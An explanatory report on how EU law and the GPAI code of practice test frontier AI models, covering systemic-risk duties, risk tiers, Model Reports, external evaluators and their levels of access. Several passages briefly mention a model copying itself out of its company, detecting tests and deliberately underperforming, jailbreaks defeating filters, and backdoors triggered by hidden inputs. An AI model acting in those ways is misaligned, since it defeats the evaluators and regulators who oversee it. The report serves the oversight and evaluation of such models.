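# How EU sandboxes, standards, conformity assessment and the code of practice would test frontier AI safety

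## Which safety checks does EU law apply to frontier models, and which to products built on them?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, even if it is based elsewhere, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The current version includes amendments from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

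"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though the AI Act does not use the term. The Act treats models separately from the products that companies build on them. The developer of a very capable model must test it and answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A product built on the model must pass an assessment before sale only if its use is sensitive, and in most of those cases the company assesses the product itself.

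### Models and systems

The Act treats models as essential components of AI systems. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and the OpenAI language models it runs on are models. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which act on their surroundings as well as answering questions. The European Commission regards an agent as a system that will usually contain a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply.

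A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Because this definition is vague, the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, so the threshold is low by current standards.

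The provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not customers pay. For models, only the provider has duties. The rules for systems also apply to others, including the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The line between model and system is less clean in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* is the title of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026)

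 and also the problem it addresses: laws such as the Act give different duties to model providers and system providers, while the meaning of both terms remains unsettled. Safety filters show the difficulty. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can put a separate program in front of the model to block them. The separate program may protect users of the company's own chatbot and be missing when another firm reaches the same model through different software. Where one company makes both model and chatbot, it owes both sets of duties anyway. The unclear boundary matters most where two companies share the work.

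### How the EU checks a product

The EU regulates AI systems with a method it already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module within the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common rules for product safety, which supplies the Act's terms and its procedures for conformity assessment and market surveillance.

Legislators write requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk AI system must be accurate and robust, and a human must be able to oversee it. European standardisation organisations then turn these requirements into technical standards at the Commission's request. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume the product meets the requirements the standard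 covers.

A product must go through a conformity assessment before sale to show that it meets the law. Depending on the product, the provider either does the assessment alone or uses a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Once the product is on sale, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, carry out inspections and order the product off the market.

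Only high-risk AI systems go through all of these checks. Some are high-risk because they have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Chatbots and image generators mostly face lighter transparency duties. When the Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

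### Why the most capable models have separate rules

The product method assesses a product against its intended use. For example, an assessor can check whether a recruitment tool ranks applicants accurately and without discrimination. A general-purpose model has no single use to test against, and its weaknesses can pass into every product that other companies build on it. Articles 51 to 56 of the Act therefore cover models separately, and only the Commission enforces them.

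The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the large-scale harms the Commission has in mind include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. An assessment of a recruitment tool would be unlikely to cover any of these.

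A model enters the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

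A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before a large training run begins, so it should normally hear of a frontier model well before release. A provider can contest the classification with evidence that its model is less capable than the leading ones. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, since a model still presents a risk even if safeguards reduce it.

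Computation is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it in advance, but it is only a proxy for danger. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model, could lower the barriers to developing biological weapons. It concludes that the current rules do not seem to allow the Commission to classify ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, partly because the Act's wording is ambiguous and partly because the guidelines narrow it further. This gap is serious for specialised scientific models, but it matters less for the large general models usually called "frontier", whose training runs far exceed the threshold.

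Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 of the AI Act adds four duties for models with systemic risk, including open-source ones. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

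### The routes compared

Five routes can produce evidence about whether a provider's safety claims are true. They differ in what they cover and how far a company can avoid them.

| Route | What it covers | Who tests | When | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice (safety and security chapter) | Models with systemic risk | The provider, in some cases with external evaluators | Before release and while the model is on the market | No, but the duties in Article 55 are |
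| AI Office evaluation | General-purpose AI models | The AI Office or experts it appoints | When the Office decides, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, once the Office orders it |
| Regulatory sandbox | AI systems still in development | The provider, under an authority's supervision | For a limited time before sale; national sandboxes due by 2 August 2027 | No for companies; member states must offer one |
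| Harmonised standards | High-risk AI systems | The provider or a notified body, using the standard as a yardstick | During development and conformity assessment | No, but they bring a presumption of conformity |
| Notified body | Biometric systems and certain regulated products | The notified body | Before sale, under rules that apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only where the law requires outside assessment |

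No notified body certifies a frontier model itself. Notified bodies may assess only the types of AI system for which a member state has designated them. The list of types in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law, contains only systems, though one entry covers generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models. A notified body may therefore examine a medical device that contains a frontier model, but its certificate would be for the device. Among the sensitive uses in Annex III, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems.

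No authority has to approve a frontier model before release. The provider tests it, and the AI Office can check the provider's work. The voluntary 2025 code of practice gives providers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties, but it carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. According to the European Union's amending regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign the code must explain to the Commission why its own methods are adequate.

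### Who supervises a company's own products

Under the division between models and systems alone, the Commission would supervise the model of a company such as Google or OpenAI, and national authorities would supervise its chatbot. Article 75(1) largely removes that split. Its original wording, shown in an older copy of *Article 75*, gave the AI Office powers to "monitor and supervise" a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. Since July 2026 the Office has had sole authority over such systems, including those where the model and system providers belong to the same corporate group.

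There are exceptions, mostly where a sector has its own supervisors. National authorities keep responsibility for:

- AI systems related to the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined by the EU's Digital Services Act. This applies regardless of who made the underlying model.

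The AI Office's exclusive role covers providers, and deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. An unrelated employer that uses a recruitment tool therefore remains under national supervision. If a national authority suspects the tool's provider of an infringement, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. If one of these systems needs outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is formally responsible, but the Commission must have a notified body do the work.

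In October 2026, the procedural rules for the Office's new powers over systems were still only a draft, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

### What applies when

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a later release with a new name can still qualify for the 2027 deadline.

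The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions, while the European Data Protection Board and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency have called for strong enforcement. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

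The amending regulation delayed the product rules, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open their regulatory sandboxes, a year more than under the original Act. The requirements for the sensitive uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The regulation also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and, since 2 December 2026, has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It changed only one paragraph of the rules for models (Articles 51 to 56), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

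Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real". The amending text partly supports that description. It postpones most of the requirements for high-risk systems without changing them, although it also moves machinery out of the main regime into separate rules and lets the Commission waive requirements that duplicate other product laws. The duties for frontier models themselves were never postponed, so the criticism has little bearing on them.

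### One company, three releases

Suppose an American company, Halden, trains a model with 10^26 operations and releases it in the EU in January 2027. Halden must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It must also evaluate the model and address systemic risks. If Halden has signed the code of practice, it also sends the AI Office a Model Report describing its risk assessment and safeguards. The AI Office may then ask questions or run its own tests on the model. No notified body is involved, and the model carries no CE marking.

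On the same day, Halden launches a chatbot built on the model. The chatbot is an AI system, but general conversation is not a high-risk use. Halden must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content so that machines can detect it. The Act's prohibitions, such as the one on harmful manipulation, also apply. Nobody has to assess the chatbot as a product before launch. Most of the evidence about whether it could help someone plan a cyberattack will come from tests of the underlying model. The AI Office supervises the chatbot as well as the model, because Halden made both.

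In spring 2028 Halden adds a tool that sorts job applications. Annex III lists recruitment, so the high-risk requirements apply. Halden needs risk management, sound data, automatic logs and human oversight, and it must carry out a conformity assessment. It does the assessment itself because recruitment is not biometric, and it can use harmonised standards if they are available by then. It then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. Before launch it could also apply to join a regulatory sandbox, including an EU-level one if the AI Office uses its new power to create it. The AI Office again supervises Halden.

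If Halden had put the same tool on the market in November 2027 instead, the high-risk requirements would not have applied until it significantly changed the design. Tools intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Who develops the product also matters. If an unrelated French firm built the recruitment tool on Halden's model, the French firm would be the provider of the system and a national authority would supervise it. Halden would still have to give the firm information about the model's capabilities and limits, and the two would have to agree in writing on the technical access the firm needs to comply. The firm would normally become a model provider itself only if it retrained Halden's model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

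## What must a frontier developer test and report under the code of practice?

The code of practice describes in some detail how developers should test frontier models and report the results, but each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

### The four duties in Article 55

The AI Act's *Article 55* sets out duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security only in general terms. Providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document their adversarial testing. They must assess risks from the models' development, release and use. They must also report incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay.

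The article doesn't list tests or set a pass mark, so a company could not tell from the law alone when it had done enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies most of the missing detail. It turns the four duties into ten commitments, with appendices on risks, testing and security. The Commission appointed these independent experts, who revised the text over several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other researchers.

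### The risks every signatory must assess

Signatories must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them;
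- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A company must analyse the four listed risks whatever it expects to find. It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights, public mental health or economic security, but it decides which of these are serious enough to count as systemic.

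### From written framework to release

The company must first write a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for managing systemic risk. The company defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and describes the safeguards a model would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The company must finish the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. At least once a year after release, the company must check whether the Framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it.

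During development, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain level. Before release, it must fully assess each risk. It writes scenarios for how the risk could become real, gathers background information such as research literature, incident records and expert opinion, and then evaluates the model. Some of this testing must be open-ended, since a fixed set of questions is unlikely to reveal behaviour that nobody expected.

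The company uses the results to trace the steps by which the model could lead to harm, then estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The code allows the estimate to be a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate", which gives the AI Office much less to check.

Next the company compares the model with the risk tiers it has defined. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of the model's capabilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

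If the company finds the risk acceptable, it can go ahead. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit access to vetted users. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions).

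The same decision covers security, since a thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards. Each company sets a goal specifying which attackers it must be able to resist. Samwald and colleagues require this goal to cover outside attacks by roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The company must add any other attackers it expects, which for a frontier model could well include foreign states. It must also guard against insiders, which under the code include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

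The company must also decide who is responsible for each part of this work. For example, it can satisfy the code by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing these roles and describes this division as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

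### What goes in the Model Report

The Model Report covers a particular model, whereas the Framework covers the company's general approach. In the report, the company must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. The report must include all evaluation results that help explain the risks, a description of how the company ran and scored the tests, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

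For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples let the AI Office see what a test was like, but they are too few to show whether the scoring was reliable. If the company had scored one answer in ten wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples contained a scoring error.

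The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. A frontier model can therefore be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

After release, the company must keep monitoring the model, for example through user feedback, reports of misuse and work with independent researchers. It must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasons for releasing the model. If the company plans a change that would seriously undermine those reasons, it must complete a new assessment before making the change available. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

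Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must also report an incident if it only suspects its model was involved, as long as the link is reasonably likely.

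The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

### What counts as a good evaluation

A poor test can make a dangerous model look safe, so an appendix to the chapter sets quality rules for evaluations. The results must be accurate for the test itself, which requires large enough samples and test questions that did not appear in the training data. They must also be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers should be able to reproduce them. A later section covers whether current methods can meet this standard.

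Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, additional tools or further training. Signatories must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who misuse the model in the signatories' own risk scenarios. A company whose scenarios include only unskilled attackers can therefore justify a less demanding test. Testers must also give the model the kind of tools it will have in real products, and reduce the chance that it detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

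A company must also test its safeguards, including by trying to defeat them. The more its decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

The code also requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. A relevant PhD or three years of relevant work would be evidence of this. Where appropriate, the team must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also needs enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can spot software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable evaluation period for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless an exemption applies.

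In many places the code requires methods that are at least "state of the art", meaning ahead of best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best for assessing and mitigating risks. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, but it depends partly on what the companies that have to meet it accept.

### A biological risk, step by step

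Halden, the imaginary company from the previous section, plans to release its model in the EU on 20 January 2027. It is concerned that the model could help someone with no training in biology make a biological weapon. All the figures in this example are invented.

Halden notifies the Commission on 1 October 2026, so it must finish its Framework by 29 October. It defines two tiers for this risk, based on a set of harmless practice tasks. A model reaches the first tier if novices who use it complete at least 25 percentage points more of the tasks than novices who have only a search engine. It reaches the second tier if it gives trained biologists the same advantage. Halden commits to releasing a first-tier model only with strong safeguards and to not releasing a second-tier model. The AI Office has a copy of the Framework by 5 November.

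Halden's main scenario is a lone novice who relies on a chatbot for advice. Its staff read the scientific literature and ask biosecurity experts where someone without training would usually fail. They then identify which of these points the model could make a difference at, and design the practice tasks to match.

The testers use a version of the model that has not learned to refuse requests. Novices who use it complete 21 percentage points more of the tasks than the comparison group. That is below the limit of 25, but Halden applies a safety margin of 10 points in case its testers did not bring out the model's full ability, so it treats the model as having reached the first tier. Trained biologists gain only 2 points, so the model is still some way short of the second tier.

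Under its own Framework, Halden now needs strong safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter and strengthens its protection against theft. It then repeats the assessment while specialists try to break through the safeguards, and the advantage the model gives novices falls to 3 points. Halden estimates that the remaining harm is very unlikely but would be very severe. Its management judges this risk acceptable, and the company sends the Model Report to the AI Office on the day of release.

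In April an independent researcher publishes a jailbreak that gets past the filter. Halden relied on that filter to justify releasing the model, so it must reassess the risk and update the Model Report within a reasonable time.

| Step | Document | Who has judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tiers | Framework | Halden; the AI Office has a copy |
| Writing scenarios and modelling the risk | Working records, later described in the Model Report | Halden |
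| Testing the model and its safeguards | Test results and samples | Halden, and external evaluators unless an exemption applies |
| Estimating the risk and deciding to release | Written justification | Halden's management |
| Release | Model Report | Halden; the AI Office can now review it |
| Monitoring | Updated Model Report, and incident reports if needed | Halden first, then the AI Office if it chooses |

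The AI Office has two chances to object before or at release, when it receives the Framework and when it receives the Model Report, but Halden does not have to wait for a reply to either.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Halden chose the limit of 25 points itself. If it had chosen 35, the test result plus the safety margin, 31 points, would have been below the limit, and its Framework would not have required the additional safeguards. The AI Office could object that a limit of 35 is not "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but it would have no official figure to cite. Samwald and colleagues specify encryption strength and a typical attacker's budget, but they set no limit for acceptable risk.

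Critics see this as self-assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

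*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without being accountable for these decisions or required to disclose them as decisions. This is too strong for signatories, which must justify their risk tiers to the AI Office and keep records of key decisions. But outsiders see summaries at best, so Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible while leaving companies free to make them.

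GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If a rival of Halden's tested students instead of novices, or used different tasks, the AI Office could not tell from the scores which model was more dangerous. The paper also finds that companies concentrate on evaluating the standard public version of a model and are less consistent in evaluating other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes. If Halden later gave vetted biologists a version with fewer restrictions, the AI Office could learn little about that version's risk from tests of the public chatbot.

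Defenders of company-set tiers usually argue that a fixed limit would soon be out of date. The drafting chairs and vice-chairs have made this argument about the Act's compute threshold, though not about risk tiers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. A biological test could likewise become too easy as models improve, or turn out to measure the wrong skill. The chapter calls finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge".

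This is a good reason not to write a permanent number into the code, but a weaker reason for every company to have its own, because the AI Office could publish common limits and revise them regularly. The chairs recommended updating the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. Common limits would also have drawbacks. The AI Office would have to defend figures on which the science is unsettled, and companies might design their tests so that results fall just below the limits.

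The statement also supports the complaint that the procedure could burden the wrong companies. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest their classification. The code already lets smaller companies submit less detailed Model Reports, and it sets lighter requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

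### Who has signed, and what a signature is worth

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

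Fewer companies have to follow the procedure described here than have signed the code. The Safety and Security chapter matters only for models with systemic risk, and the signatories include several smaller firms that are not known for frontier models. Companies can still sign, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

The code is likely to affect even companies that do not sign it. GovAI notes that it informs how the Commission judges the "alternative adequate means" of compliance that these companies present instead. Mätzler, who represents model providers, infers from the AI Office's first information requests that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A company that refuses to sign therefore has more freedom to choose its methods but has to explain more to the Commission.

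The Commission says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. Signatories also take part in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

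Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the law, and Samwald and colleagues write that adhering to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance either. Article 55 lets providers rely on the code only until a harmonised standard exists, and the code lacks the presumption of conformity that such a standard would bring. The Commission could therefore find Halden's assessment inadequate even if Halden completed every step in its example.

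The July 2026 amendments changed who assesses the code. The original Article 56(6) (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) gave the task jointly to the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. It also allowed the Commission to approve a code formally and give it "general validity within the Union". Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, the Commission makes the assessment alone, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It must assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, monitor whether the code achieves its objectives, and publish its assessment of the code's adequacy. The amended paragraph no longer includes the power to give a code general validity.

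The Commission and the Board have confirmed that the code is adequate, but they assessed its text and not whether OpenAI's or Google's risk tiers are sensible. In September 2026 the Commission's page still offered the 10 July 2025 version. If the Commission followed the two-year interval that the chairs suggested, the first review would come in mid-2027.

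## When do outside evaluators test a model, and how much access do they get?

Companies that follow the code of practice must have outside evaluators test a frontier model before release, unless the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one or nobody qualified is available. The code is less definite about their access. It suggests at least 20 business days of testing, but some evaluators of leading models in 2026 had three days.

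### Who tests, and when

Appendix 3.5 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own staff. Their tests are part of the full risk assessment, so they must happen before release. The evaluators can't veto the release, but the company must explain in its Model Report why it chose them, what access it gave them, and whether their findings influenced its decision.

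An evaluator needs experience testing models and expertise in the relevant risk. It must also keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets it sees. "Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the company financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions. The code does not forbid fees, and a later section covers what happens when companies pay their own assessors.

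After release, a separate rule requires the company to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it exists. The company cannot punish evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The code sets no such limit for findings from pre-release tests, which could still affect the launch.

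### When a company can skip outside testing

The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risk unacceptable. The reference model must also either have gone through the full risk assessment, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

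The new model must meet three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the company can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

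Suppose outside evaluators tested the model Halden released in January 2027, which solves 60% of the tasks in a general benchmark. In June, Halden releases a cheaper version with the same safeguards, which solves 50% and also does worse on biology and hacking. Halden can skip outside testing for that version. In October, it releases a successor that solves 80%. Halden now needs outside evaluators for all four of the code's listed risks, even if the biology scores have not changed, because general ability counts too.

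Small updates are harder to judge. If versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 each score three percentage points higher than the one before, Halden might call every step minor. The code seems to prevent this, because a version that skipped outside testing has not completed the full assessment and so cannot become the new reference for later comparisons. Halden would have to compare version 1.3 with the original, a nine-point gap. But the code gives no figure for "minor", and Halden makes the first judgement. The AI Office sees Halden's reasons only in the Model Report.

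The exemption also depends on benchmarks that can still measure differences between models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. A more dangerous successor could not score higher. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out a test this easy, but companies will have to replace their benchmarks often.

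The second exemption applies if a company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For Halden, that could mean a wider safety margin in its biological test. The call and 20 business days of testing would take eight weeks, so for a release on 20 January Halden would have to open the call by 25 November, or earlier if work stopped for Christmas.

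A company could search honestly for an outside evaluator and still not find one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous external evaluations. The code does not specify what fee or terms a company must offer. But if Halden offered three days with the public chatbot and nobody accepted, it would have a weak case for the exemption, because the code separately requires it to give evaluators adequate time and access.

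### What each kind of access can show

Evaluators' access limits which questions they can answer. A company may offer one kind of access in the table or several together.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered interface, as ordinary users have | Whether common tricks get harmful help out of the product | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
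| Version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether a poor result comes from inability, weak prompts or deliberate underperformance |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model failed, refused or noticed that it was in a test | Any reasoning the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning and output probabilities | What further training could bring out, and how likely a rare answer is | Which internal processes produce the behaviour |
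| Weights and internal states | Signs of hidden abilities, planted triggers or deliberate underperformance | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Internal documents and systems | Whether the company's claims match its own results and incidents | Problems that the company has not noticed or disclosed |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with and without safeguards. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio also asked the version without biological safeguards to rebuild biology AI models from published papers, and it reached 83% of the original models' performance. The refusal rate helps to show how hard it is to get dangerous help from the product, while the rebuilding score helps to show how much skill is available to someone who gets past the safeguards. An evaluator with access to only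 the public chatbot could not have measured the rebuilding score.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. Evaluators' access to it matters most for models that users can download or fine-tune, since an attacker could fine-tune them too. Output probabilities are the likelihoods a model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. Evaluators can use them to estimate how likely a particular answer is without running the model thousands of times to see how often it appears.

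Evaluators can get the deepest access without the company handing over a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can examine the model's internal states through an interface on the company's servers, or work at the company's offices.

### How much access is "appropriate"?

The code requires "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", to internal states and the version with the fewest safeguards, but it does not say when these are appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer. Its survey of public evaluation reports found that outside evaluators often could only query the model, received little information they could verify, and had days rather than weeks. The paper argues that wider access could reduce false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous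 ability. It argues that wider access could also reduce false positives, where evaluators overestimate a dangerous ability, because they could repeat more tests and would know more about the model.

Outside evaluators' access can be divided into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Model access can be black-box (queries and answers, sometimes with visible reasoning), grey-box (some internal data and fine-tuning) or white-box (full access to the model's internal workings). The information covers training data, the product's set-up, the company's own tests and its safeguards. A company could share as little about its own tests as a yes-or-no assurance, or as much as the full reports and transcripts. As an example of the minimum, OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

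More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. When time is short, output probabilities let evaluators reach a reliable result with fewer runs. But documents are a poor substitute for deeper access to the model. For example, a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, is very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data.

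The code's glossary allows an "appropriate" measure to be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each:

- **Level 1, best practice:** black-box access, including visible reasoning and a version without safety training, with basic information and at least 20 business days. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
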